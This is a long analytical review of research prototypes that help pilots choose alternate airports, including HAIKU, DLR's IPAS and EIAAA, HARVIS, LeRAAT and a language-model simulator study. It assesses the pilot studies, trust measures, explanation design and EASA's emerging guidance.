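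The crew's ranking is the same throughout, so the ranking alone does not determine the route. The pilots also need to know how the planner trades one aim against another. The separate scores help because they would show that Route A scores 20 points lower on each of the other aims.

### Six pilots between Marseille and Munich

Hentati and colleagues tested the three versions with a cognitive walkthrough, in which researchers guide users through tasks on an early design and ask them to think aloud. The six airline pilots had flown an average of 9,045 hours, and each evaluated all three versions. They considered a regional flight from Marseille to Munich in four kinds of weather, one for each season.

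The researchers expected 2A to support decisions better than 1B, and 2B to do better still. Because they had so few pilots, they reported only descriptive results and ran no significance tests.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Usefulness, from 1 to 10 | 1B highest, then 2B, then 2A; all above 5 |
| Usability questionnaire | 1B and 2A better overall than 2B |
| Trust in AI, out of 5 | About 2.75, with no clear change after using the assistants |

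Pilots rated the assistant's usefulness compared with being alone in the cockpit. That is a low standard, because airliners normally have two pilots. The researchers call the trust rating average in one place and already good in another. "Average" is fairer, because the rating is close to the middle of the scale.

In interviews, the pilots said they liked communicating through intentions and preferred 1B because it gave them several options. They also suggested adding voice interaction and using colours to show the situation at each airport. The colours would need careful thresholds, given how the red marks influenced pilots in the Hanover experiment.

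The researchers noticed that pilots decided quickly with 2A and took longer with 1B and 2B. They suggest that some pilots may have accepted the single route even if it was not the best one for them. This would fit the Flight Planning Testbed, where most pilots who received a finished route did not closely examine its margin from the storm. However, 2A offered a single route only when the threat was minor, so a quick decision may have been reasonable. Hentati and colleagues did not report decision times or test whether pilots accepted worse routes under 2A.

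Offering more routes also has a drawback, because comparing them takes effort. The researchers point out that their pilots had plenty of time. A crew under pressure might not be able to use three options.

The walkthrough is also weak evidence about EASA's levels, because the versions differed mainly in how many routes they offered and how they selected them. EASA's description of collaboration includes dividing the work differently as the situation changes, and none of the versions did this. The pilots' preference for 1B therefore suggests that they wanted several routes to compare, but gives little indication of whether they would want an assistant that negotiates.

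### One aim, several readings

The pilots understood passenger comfort and profitability well but found cognitive comfort harder to assess. It could mean fewer turns, less radio traffic, a familiar airport or a decision that leaves more time to prepare the landing. It can also differ between two pilots in the same cockpit, since the captain may know an airport that the first officer has never seen. Hentati and colleagues conclude that pilots need training on the model behind each intention.

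Even an aim that seems clear can have more than one meaning. Suppose a route around storms is smooth but takes 40 minutes longer, so 30 passengers will miss their last connection of the day. If the planner counts turbulence under passenger comfort and missed connections under profitability, it will recommend the longer route to a crew that puts comfort first. But the captain may have chosen comfort because she did not want anyone to spend the night in the terminal.

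The captain and the planner both have "passenger comfort" as their first priority, so comparing their stated aims would show no discrepancy even if they meant different things by it. The fuel figure in the Hanover experiment was ambiguous in the same way.

Intentions can also be undeclared or masked, which makes them hard to identify, as Hentati and colleagues note, citing the philosopher Michael Bratman. A captain who is worried about what the diversion will cost the airline might still hesitate to put profitability first on a screen that the first officer can see. The planner would then optimise for an aim that does not fully match what the captain wants.

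Other aims are missing from the triangle. The captain in the Copenhagen example wanted an airport near a hospital that could treat a stroke, which is neither passenger comfort in the ordinary sense nor profitability. The designers built the assistant for bad weather and airport closures, so this is a limit on its scope rather than a mistake. But a crew using it in a medical emergency would need to know that ranking comfort first might not make it favor airports near a suitable hospital.

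There is still a good argument for asking the crew for its aims. A planner that does not ask has to use its designers' assumptions, which can be just as wrong. The scores also give the crew a chance to discover a misunderstanding. If the longer route scores 90 for passenger comfort despite the missed connections, the captain can see that the planner's measure of comfort differs from hers. She may not notice this if she accepts the route without looking at the score.

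Designers could replace "passenger comfort" with separate settings for a smooth flight and for connections. That would remove this ambiguity but give pilots more to adjust, and with enough settings the triangle would resemble NASA's sliders. A broad aim saves the crew effort because it leaves out details, but the planner can then handle those details differently from how the crew intended without the crew noticing.

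### Simulator trials and 165 requirements

CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1* records that HAIKU had carried out a first round of validation by February 2024. According to *Human-AI Teaming for Cockpit Assistance* (dos Reis, Villani and colleagues, 2024), the designers planned to use simulations to compare different ways of dividing the work, then test a final version in a high-fidelity trial. They looked for hazards using STPA, a method for mapping who controls what in a system and identifying how each control action could cause harm. They treated the pilots and the assistant as parts of one system, so a misunderstanding between them would count as a design problem.

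By 2025, the assistant used supervised machine learning, in which software learns from examples with known answers. Kirwan reports that it could identify up to three suitable airports in less than a minute, whereas a crew might need 12 to 15 minutes to find one. Offering up to three fits what the pilots had asked for in the walkthrough. But the crew's time covers their whole search, while the assistant's covers only its calculation, and the crew would still have to check its suggestions.

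Twelve pilots took part in simulations of the assistant. According to Kirwan, they noticed when something was wrong, and the cause was usually an error in the assistant's database. This is encouraging, but unless the researchers planted errors and counted how many the pilots missed, the results would not include errors that nobody noticed. The pilots also knew they were using a prototype, which Kirwan gives as the reason they did not trust it too much. An airline crew that had used a reliable version for years might be less careful.

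Kirwan does not report which airports the 12 pilots chose, how long they took or how well they understood the situation. CORDIS's *Human AI teaming Knowledge and Understanding for aviation safety* lists a second validation report on the work after the first round. The published papers on the assistant give no measured results from the planned high-fidelity trial, so they do not show whether stating an aim helps crews choose better airports or catch more discrepancies.

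Kirwan's main subject is a set of 165 human factors requirements, written as questions for the people who design such assistants. He developed it within HAIKU, and 51 of the requirements overlap with EASA's guidance. Twelve of the 165 deal directly with shared situational awareness. He publishes five of these in a selection, and gives the HAIKU team's answers to three of them for the route assistant:

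| Question | Answer for the route assistant |
|---|---|
| Does the AI build its own representation of the situation? | Yes, from data on European airports, the weather, the aircraft, its passengers and its fuel |
| Can the crew access that representation? | Yes. The crew sees the suggested airports on a map and as icons, and can open an explanation |
| Does the interface help the crew and the AI stay "on the same page"? | Yes. The icons and the explanation show which factors the assistant prioritised |

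The other two questions are whether the AI offers a diagnosis, a solution and the likely consequences in complex situations, and whether the user can tell when a problem is resolved.

The answer to the second question is less reassuring than it looks, because the three airports on the map are the result of the assistant's reasoning, not the data behind it. Kirwan does not say whether the explanation gives the age of the weather reports.

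Several requirements outside the group of 12 are at least as relevant to finding discrepancies. They cover whether users know the AI's data sources, whether they can view data that it ignored, and whether they have enough displays without AI to check the situation independently. Others cover whether users have seen the AI give wrong advice during training. The HAIKU pilots had not learned to recognise such advice.

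The assistant could consider some factors that simpler planners leave out, such as whether the airline had a contract for maintenance or ground handling at an airport, which would have helped the Copenhagen crew with Billund. Kirwan's examples of its data do not include other aircraft diverting to the same place, the factor that mattered at Hanover, though he does not claim to list everything.

He also says that the team was still adjusting the training so that recommendations would fit pilots' expertise and preferences. This would reduce disagreements, but the assistant could also learn the pilots' mistakes. A planner trained on the choices of NASA's crews, for example, might have learned to prefer the long runway at Colorado Springs.

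Kirwan does not name any change that the requirements led to in the route assistant. He says only that the questions helped the team think through roles and sense-making. For another HAIKU prototype, which helps a single pilot recover from a sudden shock, the review raised 27 issues and led to specific refinements, such as showing more clearly whether the AI was on. The reviews usually took the design teams a full day, and the teams found them useful. Nobody compared the route assistant before and after its review, so any benefit to pilots is untested.

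### Who answers for a joint decision

Pilots have a reason to be wary of a collaborative assistant even if it gives good advice. Kirwan describes a possible double bind in court after an accident. A lawyer can ask pilots who followed the AI's advice why they did not see that it was wrong, and can ask pilots who rejected it why they did not follow it.

Aviation safety depends on people reporting their own mistakes. Under a principle called Just Culture, which European law has included since 2014, the industry tries to learn from mistakes instead of punishing them, unless someone was reckless or meant harm. Kirwan warns that AI could be "a major deal-breaker for unions and professional associations" if their members might face prosecution with little legal precedent. This is his own assessment, not a survey of pilots or a statement by a union. He suggests running hypothetical cases to find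 out how courts might handle accidents involving AI before one happens.

Stating an aim could make the problem worse. Kirwan's requirements include keeping logs for investigators. If a captain put airline profitability first and the flight ended in an accident, the log would show that choice, even though the planner had treated safety as fixed. Pilots who foresee this may never select profitability, which would give the planner a less accurate account of their aims. Strong protection for the logs might help, but the HAIKU trials did not examine this.

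Designers differ on how far to treat the software as a member of the team. Dos Reis and colleagues analyse the crew and the assistant together because each depends on the other. Kirwan supports research on human-AI teams but warns that giving software a human identity may lead people to hand over responsibility to it or doubt themselves instead of the machine. He includes in his requirements the question of whether the human makes the final decision when people and software can negotiate.

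An assistant's purpose also affects how pilots will see it. HAIKU designed its route assistant for a normal crew of two, whose roles would not change. JARVIS, another EU-funded project, is studying an assistant that could support a single pilot for part or all of a flight. Collins Aerospace and Boeing developed the assistant, and the German Aerospace Center tested it with 21 commercial pilots in September and October 2025, according to CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*.

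The JARVIS pilots worked through three situations in a cockpit simulator: taxiing and take-off, cruise, and approach and landing. They did each one once with the assistant and once without it. The researchers tracked the pilots' eye movements, recorded their strategic decisions and studied their workload and situational awareness. This design can show much more than HAIKU's walkthrough because it compares the same pilots with and without help. The team was still analysing the data when CORDIS described the trial.

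### From guidance to rules

EASA's levels come from guidance it has been developing in stages. Issue 2 of its concept paper on AI, published in March 2024, covers Levels 1 and 2 and is aimed at machine learning. In June 2026, the agency released a draft of Issue 3 for comment until 12 August. *EASA Releases Latest Issue of Its Concept Paper on Artificial Intelligence for Comment* (EASA, 2026) says the draft adds Level 3 and techniques other than machine learning, including symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and knowledge. That addition could matter for planners with hand-written formulas, such as NASA's.

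The agency has also begun turning the guidance into rules. On 10 November 2025 it published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA wrote it in response to the EU's AI Act and wants a framework it can later extend to more areas of aviation. According to the trade site Unmanned Airspace, the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and includes human factors, and a second proposal is planned for 2026.

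*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 10 September that the public comment period had ended in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. The second proposal will apply the general framework to individual domains of aviation. The requirements could therefore still change, and designers do not yet have a final European rule on how a route assistant should share awareness with its crew.

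EASA warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", and wants authorities to ask whether the oversight role expected of people is realistic in abnormal situations. It also proposes that organisations might not need to qualify an AI tool if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If this applied to an airline's dispatch software, the dispatcher would need to check a recommended airport against a separate source of weather data. Checking it against the same download the software used would not provide much protection.

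Ryan reports that FOR-DEC AI, cockpit software made by Kairós Aeroespacial, was one of ten finalists from 50 submissions in a competition at EASA's AI conference in Cologne that September. It is meant to help crews organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty, much like the decision routine it is named after. Kairós says the pilot still makes the decision and can trace the software's reasoning. These are the company's own claims, and reaching the final is not evidence that crews using the software notice more of its mistakes.

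## The German Aerospace Center's alternate-airport assistants: how much explanation pilots need

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has developed two lines of software that suggest alternate airports to pilots, and in both, the designers put much of their effort into explaining the suggestions. The Intelligent Pilot Advisory System (IPAS) monitors the route and destination throughout a flight. The other line came from research on flying airliners with a single pilot and led in 2025 to the Explainable Intelligent Alternate Airport Assistant. All of these tools are research prototypes.

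Pilots who tried the assistants often asked for more explanation, especially about where the data came from. But in the one experiment that compared versions with and without explanatory pages, the pages had no clear effect on pilots' trust in the system. None of the studies measured whether pilots noticed a wrong or incomplete recommendation.

### Six icons for each airport

DLR started work on IPAS in 2021, initially for emergencies. When something on the aircraft fails, the system shows how the failure affects the flight and what an alternate airport must offer as a result. It then lists airports, each with an overall rating and six coloured icons for distance, runway, wind, weather, visibility and airport operations. A pilot who taps an airport sees the individual values behind the icons.

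Würfel and Flemisch (2024) describe the idea behind this display in *Human System Exploration for the AI-based flight deck decision support system IPAS*. The software gives pilots pieces of information from its calculation, and the pilots use what they already know to explain the rating to themselves. For example, a captain who sees a red wind icon and a crosswind of 30 knots can understand why the airport scored badly without knowing how the algorithm works.

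This suits a crew in a hurry, but the captain's explanation for the airport's low score may differ from the real one. The airport might have scored badly mainly because of its short runway, in which case she would have the facts right but misunderstand how the software used them.

Seven airline pilots tried the system in five simulated emergencies. They agreed that it helped them choose an airport and generally thought they could understand its information, although some misread its symbols. In a separate test, two pilots used IPAS together, and the researchers noticed that it seemed to improve their joint decision-making. The researchers had not set out to study this effect, so a later experiment would need to test it.

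### Eighteen pilots, with and without explanations

A system that appears only in emergencies would be unfamiliar when a crew needed it. *User-Centered Design of an Intelligent Pilot Advisory System for Non-Emergency Scenarios* (Ternus, 2024), a master's thesis written with DLR, therefore extended IPAS to ordinary flights. A vertical timeline shows the route with an icon for each event ahead. An event can be information, a notification of something that may have a minor effect on the flight, or a warning that the crew may have to divert. Another page lists the nearest alternate airports.

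Ternus tested two versions with 18 professional pilots in a simulated Airbus cockpit, nine per version. Both versions showed the messages, the advice and the airport ratings. One version also had two explanatory pages. The first page gave the reasons for a message and for the advice, the source of the data and a confidence level. The second listed the values behind an airport's rating.

Each pilot flew two scenarios to Munich. On the flight from Dublin, the forecast crosswind rose above the company's limit, and on the flight from Madrid, snow threatened to close both runways. The pilots thought aloud, filled in questionnaires after each flight and gave an interview at the end. Ternus had prepared the messages and ratings by hand with help from experts, so no AI was running.

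The table shows the average scores after the second flight.

| Measure | With explanations | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Usability, out of 100 | 77.2 | 76.1 |
| Trust in computers, 1 to 5 | 3.43 | 3.26 |
| Trust index from air traffic control, seven-point scale | 4.67 | 4.37 |
| Trust questions based on EASA's guidance, 1 to 5 | 3.48 | 3.46 |
| "Enough information to trust the system adequately", 1 to 5 | 3.78 | 2.67 |

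Usability scores averaged 75.5 across both groups and flights, above the 68 usually taken as average. Sixteen of the 18 pilots said they would like to use the assistant regularly.

Only the last row shows a significant difference in trust, and the evidence for it is weak. Ternus reports p < 0.05, but a two-sided test that ignores tied answers gives p ≈ 0.06. The pilots also answered about 40 questions on trust after each flight, so one difference of this size could easily arise by chance. After the first flight, the groups did not differ significantly on this question.

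The interviews were more favourable. Pilots who had the explanatory pages said the pages helped, and one described how his initial distrust faded as he read more. Seven of the nine pilots in each group wanted more explanatory detail than they were given.

The questionnaires may have missed a real effect, because each group had only nine pilots and several pilots who had access to explanations forgot they could tap a message to open them. After a reminder, two of these pilots began using the explanation page on the second flight, and their answers about whether they had sufficient information changed. An explanation that a pilot has to remember to open may not help much on a busy flight.

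More trust would not necessarily have been a good result, because the experiment could not distinguish justified trust from overreliance. Experts had helped write the advice, so a pilot who followed all of it without thinking would have done fine. Ternus lists the lack of objective measures among the experiment's limitations.

### Equal weights and a jammed rudder

DLR's single-pilot research took a different approach to ranking. A pilot flying alone has nobody to help collect information, and earlier DLR studies found that choosing an alternate could take up to 20 minutes. An aircraft cruising at 450 knots covers 150 nautical miles in that time, which may put some airports out of reach.

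*Evaluation of an Alternate Airport Assistant Prototype* (Paul, González Cabeza and Schmitz, 2025) describes a tool that first lets the pilot filter airports by approach type, wind, distance, fuel on arrival and stop margin, which is the length of runway left after the aircraft stops. Runways appear in green or red, and hovering over a red one shows the reason, such as too much crosswind. The calculation accounts for failures on the aircraft.

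The tool then ranks airports with TOPSIS, a standard method that uses no machine learning. It compares each airport with two imaginary ones, one with the best value on every factor and one with the worst. An airport's score is its distance from the worst divided by the sum of its distances from both. Five factors count equally: stop margin, fuel on arrival, distance, crosswind and forecast storm clouds.

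This simplified example uses invented numbers and only two factors, each scored from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Billund scores 1.0 for distance and 0.4 for crosswind, and Hamburg scores 0.7 for both.

- Billund: √(1.0² + 0.4²) ≈ 1.08 from the worst and 0.60 from the best, so 1.08 / 1.68 ≈ 0.64
- Hamburg: √(0.7² + 0.7²) ≈ 0.99 from the worst and √(0.3² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.42 from the best, so 0.99 / 1.41 ≈ 0.70

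Adding the values would have produced a tie at 1.4. TOPSIS ranks Hamburg first because it has no weak point. A pilot told only that all the factors count equally couldn't work out the ranking.

In a study of the prototype, fourteen pilots worked through two malfunctions over a video link but could not operate the software themselves. In the first scenario, a flight from Stockholm to Rome, a jammed rudder limited the crosswind for landing to 15 knots on a day of strong winds over Germany. In the second, a flight from Marseille to Stavanger, the aircraft lost one of its hydraulic systems. The crew could lower the landing gear but not raise it again, so breaking off a landing would greatly increase fuel consumption and limit the choice of alternate airports.

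Most of the 14 pilots rated most of the features as helpful, and 11 rated the tool's support on the second flight favourably. The weakest feature was a chart that used coloured bars to compare airports. Four pilots said the bars were harder to interpret because the software scaled each one to the largest value in its column. The study found no significant differences by age, rank or experience, but with so few pilots it would have detected only large ones. Paul and colleagues did not record decision times or test whether pilots caught errors.

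### Four modes and a place for the pilot's own choice

*Development of the Explainable Intelligent Alternate Airport Assistant (EIAAA)* (Niermann, Küls and colleagues, 2025) describes the newer assistant, which runs on an electronic flight bag and evaluates 16 categories of information. These include traffic and the capacity of airports and airspace, so it covers at least part of what the assistant in the Hanover experiment left out.

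The crew chooses one of four modes, which set the weights:

| Mode | What counts most |
|---|---|
| Situational awareness (normal flight) | Weather on arrival and on the way, approach types, airport and airspace capacity |
| Medical | Flying time, weather, medical care at the airport, travel time to the hospital |
| Technical | Approach types, flying time, spare runway and taxiway length, maintenance |
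| Land as soon as possible | Weather at landing, time to landing, approach procedures |

In every mode, the assistant normally suggests only airports that are within the limits set by law, the airline and the manufacturer. If no airport meets them, it suggests those with the lowest risk and warns the crew.

The three best airports appear on a map in green, yellow and pink. Each has a ring around it that is fuller the higher the airport's rating, so the crew can see whether the second-best airport is rated close to the best. A table lists the details, with the most heavily weighted factors at the top. In a comparison mode, rows where all three airports are equal turn grey and move to the bottom. Another panel shows the facts that could lead to a diversion, their consequences and the high-priority factors, which the crew can change.

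Pilots can also replace the third airport with one they choose, and the table then compares it with the assistant's top two. This goes further than NASA's ground station, which could rate an airport on request, because the pilot's choice stays on screen beside the alternatives.

The designers want the assistant's choices to match pilots' mental models so that crews come to trust it on normal flights, but this can make those choices less accurate. Niermann and colleagues found that pilots prioritized and more readily accepted airports ahead of the aircraft, especially those within about 30 degrees of its heading. This preference is partly practical, since the aircraft keeps moving while the crew decides. But Niermann and colleagues also acknowledge that people tend to prefer what lies ahead even when the best option is behind them. If the assistant's ranking includes the same preference, its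 agreement with the crew is weaker evidence that the airport is a good choice.

The evaluation consisted of workshops in which 18 airline pilots tried the interface. The pilots disagreed about the size of the map because some did most of their planning in the app while others also used the aircraft's own map display. Niermann and colleagues claim that the assistant significantly reduces pilots' mental workload but publish no measurements to support this. They also report no test with a deliberately wrong recommendation. DLR's HAWKEYE project, which began in 2025, is meant to bring the system closer to the market.

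### Facts, weights and missing factors

An explanation can show pilots which facts the software used, how much weight it gave them and what it left out. The DLR studies differ on how well each of these works.

Pilots most clearly wanted to know the source and age of the data. In Ternus's study, all nine pilots who were given explanations valued the data source, and four of the nine who weren't given explanations asked for one. One of the four said, "I somehow lack the source of where it comes from." Participants also wanted time stamps, especially on weather reports. The EIAAA lets pilots check the source and age of any item, and alerts them when data do not come from a source certified for aviation.

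The weight the AI gave each factor was harder to convey. One version of IPAS used small green and red arrows to show whether a factor had more or less weight, and some pilots mistook them for a forecast. If a green arrow appeared next to the visibility at Billund to show that visibility counted heavily, a captain might think visibility was improving and plan an approach that depended on the improvement. The explanation would then have created a discrepancy between the captain's understanding and the AI's.

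Pilots also disagreed about what red meant in IPAS. Some thought it marked a value outside the permitted limits, and others thought it marked a value that the AI had merely rated as bad. The online prototype avoids some of this confusion by giving the reason for each red runway. Sorting the table by weight, as the EIAAA does, may be clearer than arrows, but Niermann and colleagues do not report whether pilots understood what the order meant.

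Most of the pilots Ternus interviewed liked the idea of an on-demand explanation of how IPAS weights its factors, and all 18 wanted to sort or change the list of alternates by criteria of their choice. They were less sure about the confidence level. Several said they would need experience with the system before they could tell how much to rely on a given level.

None of the published descriptions includes a display of what the ranking leaves out. Pilots had to identify the missing factors themselves, and they did this well when researchers asked what they wanted. In the online study, 13 of the 14 pilots said the filter for the airline's preferred airports did not cover the airline's operational needs. Their suggestions included maintenance, medical care, ground handling for the aircraft type and a second runway in case one closed.

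When Ternus asked what a diversion mode should contain, six of the 18 pilots also wanted traffic information, such as the capacity of nearby airports and where other aircraft were heading. The assistant in the Hanover experiment lacked this information. Although most of Ternus's pilots did not mention it, the six who did suggest that it is better to ask pilots about missing factors while the software is being designed than to rely on them to think of these factors during a diversion.

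The EIAAA lets pilots add an airport of their choice to its table, which might also help during the flight. If the captain prefers Hamburg because its fire service can handle a damaged aircraft, she can add Hamburg and check whether any row covers fire service. If none does, she has found something the ranking leaves out. This only works if she forms her own preference before accepting the assistant's first choice.

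Researchers could test all three kinds of information with fairly small changes to these studies. They could give the assistant an old weather report, a badly chosen weight or no data on a closed runway, and count how many pilots noticed the problem with each type of explanation. Würfel and Flemisch planned further experiments on their explanations and on crews' decisions with and without the system.

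### A runway predicted from past flights

HARVIS, a European project outside DLR, developed an assistant that learns partly from data. The early plan, set out in *Aircraft Dynamic Rerouting Support* (Núñez Sánchez, Rodríguez Vázquez and colleagues, 2020), was for the software to take over the options and risks steps of FOR-DEC. *HARVIS* (Bejarano, Rodríguez Vázquez and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting assistant.

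In an emergency that allows time to think, one neural network predicts which runway the aircraft will probably use, based on the airport's weather report 30 minutes before landing. Another predicts the flight path to that runway, one position at a time. The researchers trained both networks on recorded flights and old weather reports. In severe emergencies, the assistant instead searches geometrically for paths the aircraft can fly.

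The assistant ranks the airports using preset parameters such as distance, time, fuel, weather and runway length, and pilots can change these to reorder the list. The networks do not rank them, but the predicted path can affect the distance, time and fuel. A crew that sees "32 minutes" beside an airport may treat it as a fact, although it partly depends on what earlier flights did.

Suppose that in light winds most flights to an airport have landed towards the west, because the airport wants to limit noise over a town on the other side. A network trained on these flights will predict a westward landing. A crew with a failed engine may want to land in the opposite direction, which would save ten minutes. If the system used a written rule about noise, an engineer could find it and the crew could ask to set it aside. In the network, the pattern is spread over many values, none of which stands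 for noise.

Changing the input would show part of what the network has learned. If the prediction switches to the other direction when the tailwind reaches six knots, the crew knows that wind affects the prediction, but not why the network predicts west in light winds or whether the reason applies in an emergency. If a network learned the ranking itself from pilots' past choices, the crew would have the same problem with every airport on the list. A large airport's high ranking could reflect longer runways, better hospitals or those pilots' familiarity with it.

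Eight professional pilots tried HARVIS in an Airbus A320 simulator, with an engine failure and a medical emergency on a flight from Málaga to Munich. They took an average of 4 minutes 37 seconds to choose an airport after the engine failure and 3 minutes 37 seconds in the medical emergency. The researchers call this quick, but they had no comparison group without the assistant.

After the engine failure, pilots often chose an airport other than the assistant's first option. Bejarano and colleagues describe six of the eight choices, and only one was the first option. Two pilots took the second and third options because the runways were longer, two flew farther to familiar airports with maintenance hangars, and one continued to a large airport where he expected to find mechanics. The pilots evidently did not follow the list blindly, but their choices do not show that they caught an error, because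 nobody had determined which airport was best.

All eight pilots found the assistant useful, and seven would use it in service. However, they said it lacked an "interpretative layer", because it gave them too much raw data and did not challenge their reasons as a second pilot would. Some also said they would trust it more if they knew how it produced the information and how reliable and recent the information was. But more explanation can add to the workload that the assistant is supposed to reduce. Bejarano and colleagues suggested showing fewer airports and adding traffic, closed runways and faulty landing systems to the data.

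### What DLR concluded about pilots in 2026

IPAS was part of LOKI, a four-year DLR project on cooperation between people and AI in aviation. DLR announced the results on 25 June 2026 in a text that Silicon Saxony republished as *AI Opens Up New Possibilities for Air Traffic Control and the Cockpit*. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DLR studies human-AI collaboration for future flight operations*, the researchers found that accuracy alone did not make pilots willing to rely on a recommendation. Pilots also wanted to understand its reasons and limitations so they could check it against their own experience. The researchers concluded that trust develops gradually, and that clear explanations, training and step-by-step introduction help build it.

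The trade-press account gives no figures for pilots, but the conclusion agrees with what pilots said in the IPAS interviews. DLR's displays do least to meet their wish to know a system's limitations. The Hanover experiment suggests that a general warning may not be enough.

The JARVIS trial also examined how much pilots need to know about the AI in a cockpit assistant, but its results were still pending when CORDIS described the trial.

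## Language-model advisers in the cockpit: LeRAAT and the Learjet trial

LeRAAT, a research prototype built at Stanford University, uses a large language model to advise pilots in emergencies (Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2025). A large language model is software that learns from huge amounts of text and generates its answers word by word. Planners such as DLR's accept only the inputs their designers provided for, but a pilot can give a language model any information in ordinary words, for example that a passenger seems to have had a stroke. But the model can also produce a fluent answer with no basis in its data, which researchers call a hallucination.

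There is little evidence on how language-model advisers affect pilots. Three professional pilots have tried LeRAAT in a simulator. The same laboratory tested a similar assistant with 24 test-pilot students in a Learjet, but does not appear to have published the results. *A Pilot Study* (Arnold, Robertson et al., 2025) reports that two pilots asked a language model how to set their flaps, got the wrong answer and crashed in a simulator.

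### How LeRAAT arrives at an answer

LeRAAT connects GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, to a flight simulator, with an Airbus A320neo as the example aircraft. It stays in the background until the aircraft issues a master warning or master caution, or the pilot asks a question.

LeRAAT first collects the flight parameters, the autopilot and autothrottle settings, and every message on the ECAM, the Airbus display that lists failures. The model therefore starts with the same alerts as the crew. It does not receive what the pilots have smelled, heard on the radio or learned from the cabin crew unless they type it in. It also has no data on faults that the aircraft's sensors missed.

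Next, the software looks up the runways and weather at nearby airports. Its weather report, like any planner's, may be older than the one the crew has just heard. A sentence such as "Billund has good visibility" doesn't show the report's age, as a table with a column for report times could. The version the pilots tried also had no NOTAMs, so it could have recommended Billund while the runway was closed.

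The third step is retrieval-augmented generation, which means searching a set of documents and giving the model the passages that best match the query. The researchers cut the aircraft's manuals and aviation rules into short, overlapping chunks and converted each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The software converts the query in the same way and picks the ten chunks whose lists are closest to the query's.

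The closest-matching chunk may still be the wrong one. For example, the instructions for losing one hydraulic system may read much like those for losing two. A chunk can also omit an important condition that appears in a heading on the previous page. In either case, the crew could get an accurate summary of a procedure that doesn't apply.

The software then combines the flight data, the airports, the ten chunks and the earlier conversation into one long text, called the prompt. Because the earlier conversation is included, the prompt can contain an old fuel figure as well as the current one. The software also instructs the model to answer briefly, which makes its answers quick to read but leaves little room to state the assumptions behind them.

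A pilot's question can also be ambiguous. In one of the researchers' scenarios, the aircraft may have a fuel leak, and the pilot can ask, "What's our current fuel endurance?" Suppose, with invented numbers, that the aircraft has 6,000 kg of fuel, burns 2,400 kg an hour and leaks another 1,200 kg an hour. The crew wants to land with 1,200 kg in reserve.

- Ignoring the leak: 6,000 / 2,400 = 2 hours 30 minutes
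- Including the leak: 6,000 / 3,600 = 1 hour 40 minutes
- Including the leak and keeping the reserve: 4,800 / 3,600 = 1 hour 20 minutes

The first answer does not account for the leak and is dangerous. The other two are correct but answer different questions. The pilots in the Hanover experiment had the same difficulty with the fuel column in their table. A pilot can ask LeRAAT which figure it is giving, but only if the pilot realises there is more than one.

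Finally, the model may add its own inference. In the second scenario, two hydraulic pumps fail on final approach to Seattle in poor weather. LeRAAT advised the pilot to land, predicting that more systems would fail if the flight continued. The advice may well be good, but Schlichting and colleagues do not say whether a manual passage supported the prediction or the model produced it from general knowledge, and a pilot could not tell from the advice alone.

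### Three pilots and two emergencies

Three professional pilots flew both scenarios and commented on the advice. All three valued the way LeRAAT assessed nearby airports, which a current A320 pilot called "something that's missing in other systems". They all wanted to speak to it instead of typing, and they asked for NOTAMs and more information on runway directions.

Schlichting and colleagues noticed that pilots who followed the advice resolved the situation faster than those who did not. But only three pilots took part, so this compares two people with one at best, and the researchers say that speed is not necessarily a measure of success. They planted no errors in the advice and did not test what the pilots understood. The evaluation therefore shows what three pilots liked and found missing, but not whether LeRAAT improves decisions. When the paper came out, the team was already conducting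 a quantitative study in general aviation, where pilots usually have less training than airline crews and might benefit more.

### Twenty-four test-pilot students in a Learjet

The same laboratory has since tested a language-model assistant in flight. According to Hickman, in *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots*, the assistant runs on an iPad, searches manuals and checklists, and returns guidance within seconds. The Stanford team first tested it in a full-motion simulator, where they could stage combinations of failures too dangerous for flight. Then 24 students at the US Air Force Test Pilot School flew a Learjet 25 through two scenarios, once without the assistant and once with it. The Air Force circulated the account in January 2026.

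The flights were meant to show how the assistant affected workload, decisions and the pilots' ability to diagnose confusing failures. When the account appeared, the researchers were still analysing the data and planned to publish a paper. FlightGlobal also reported that the results were pending. No paper appears to have come out by early October 2026, so the trial is not yet evidence that the assistant helps.

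The paper will need to explain how the researchers assigned the scenarios. If each pilot met the same failure twice, the second attempt would have been easier with or without the assistant. If each pilot flew one scenario with the assistant and a different one without it, any difference in results may reflect the scenarios' difficulty. Varying the order and the pairing across the 24 pilots would address both problems. Test-pilot students learn to evaluate equipment critically, so they may catch mistakes by the assistant that an ordinary crew would accept.

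Captain Jorge Cervantes, a student on the test team quoted by Hickman, said the flights taught him what information pilots trusted and what follow-up questions they asked under pressure. The team says it worked extensively to reduce hallucinations, but Hickman's account gives no error rate. A count of wrong answers and of the follow-up questions that exposed them would be especially useful.

### A wrong answer about the flaps

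Arnold and colleagues did publish results, from a simulator experiment with 23 volunteer pilots. One group could question Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 Anthropic model that could search aircraft manuals, runway data and flying videos. The other group had LISA, an alerting system that combines written rules with machine learning. LISA compares the state of the aircraft with past accidents and warns the pilot without being asked.

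The pilots had to take off from Telluride, a mountain airport in Colorado, in a fully loaded light aircraft on a very hot day. On the first flight, the engine did not produce full power, and the right decision was to abandon the take-off. On the second, the engine worked normally, but the pilots had to choose the safer runway, set the flaps correctly and climb above the mountains.

| Successful pilots | With the language model | With LISA |
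|---|---|---|
| First flight | 0% | 80% |
| Second flight | 36% | 100% |

Nine of the 11 pilots in the language-model group did not use the model on the second flight. The other two asked it about the flaps. The model advised extending them slightly, which improves takeoff in most training aircraft, but the handbook for this aircraft required the flaps to be up, and both pilots crashed.

The model could search the handbook but still gave the wrong answer. Either the search missed the right page or the model did not use it, and Arnold and colleagues do not say which. The wrong answer also matched what most of the pilots already assumed, because they and the model had applied the same general rule to an aircraft that was an exception.

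Arnold and colleagues claim that the model led directly to the two crashes. Its advice was wrong and reduced the aircraft's performance, but five of the nine pilots who did not consult the model also crashed. Since seven of the 11 pilots crashed overall, there was about a 38 per cent chance that both pilots who consulted the model would crash even if it made no difference. The claim therefore depends on the content of the advice rather than on the crash rates.

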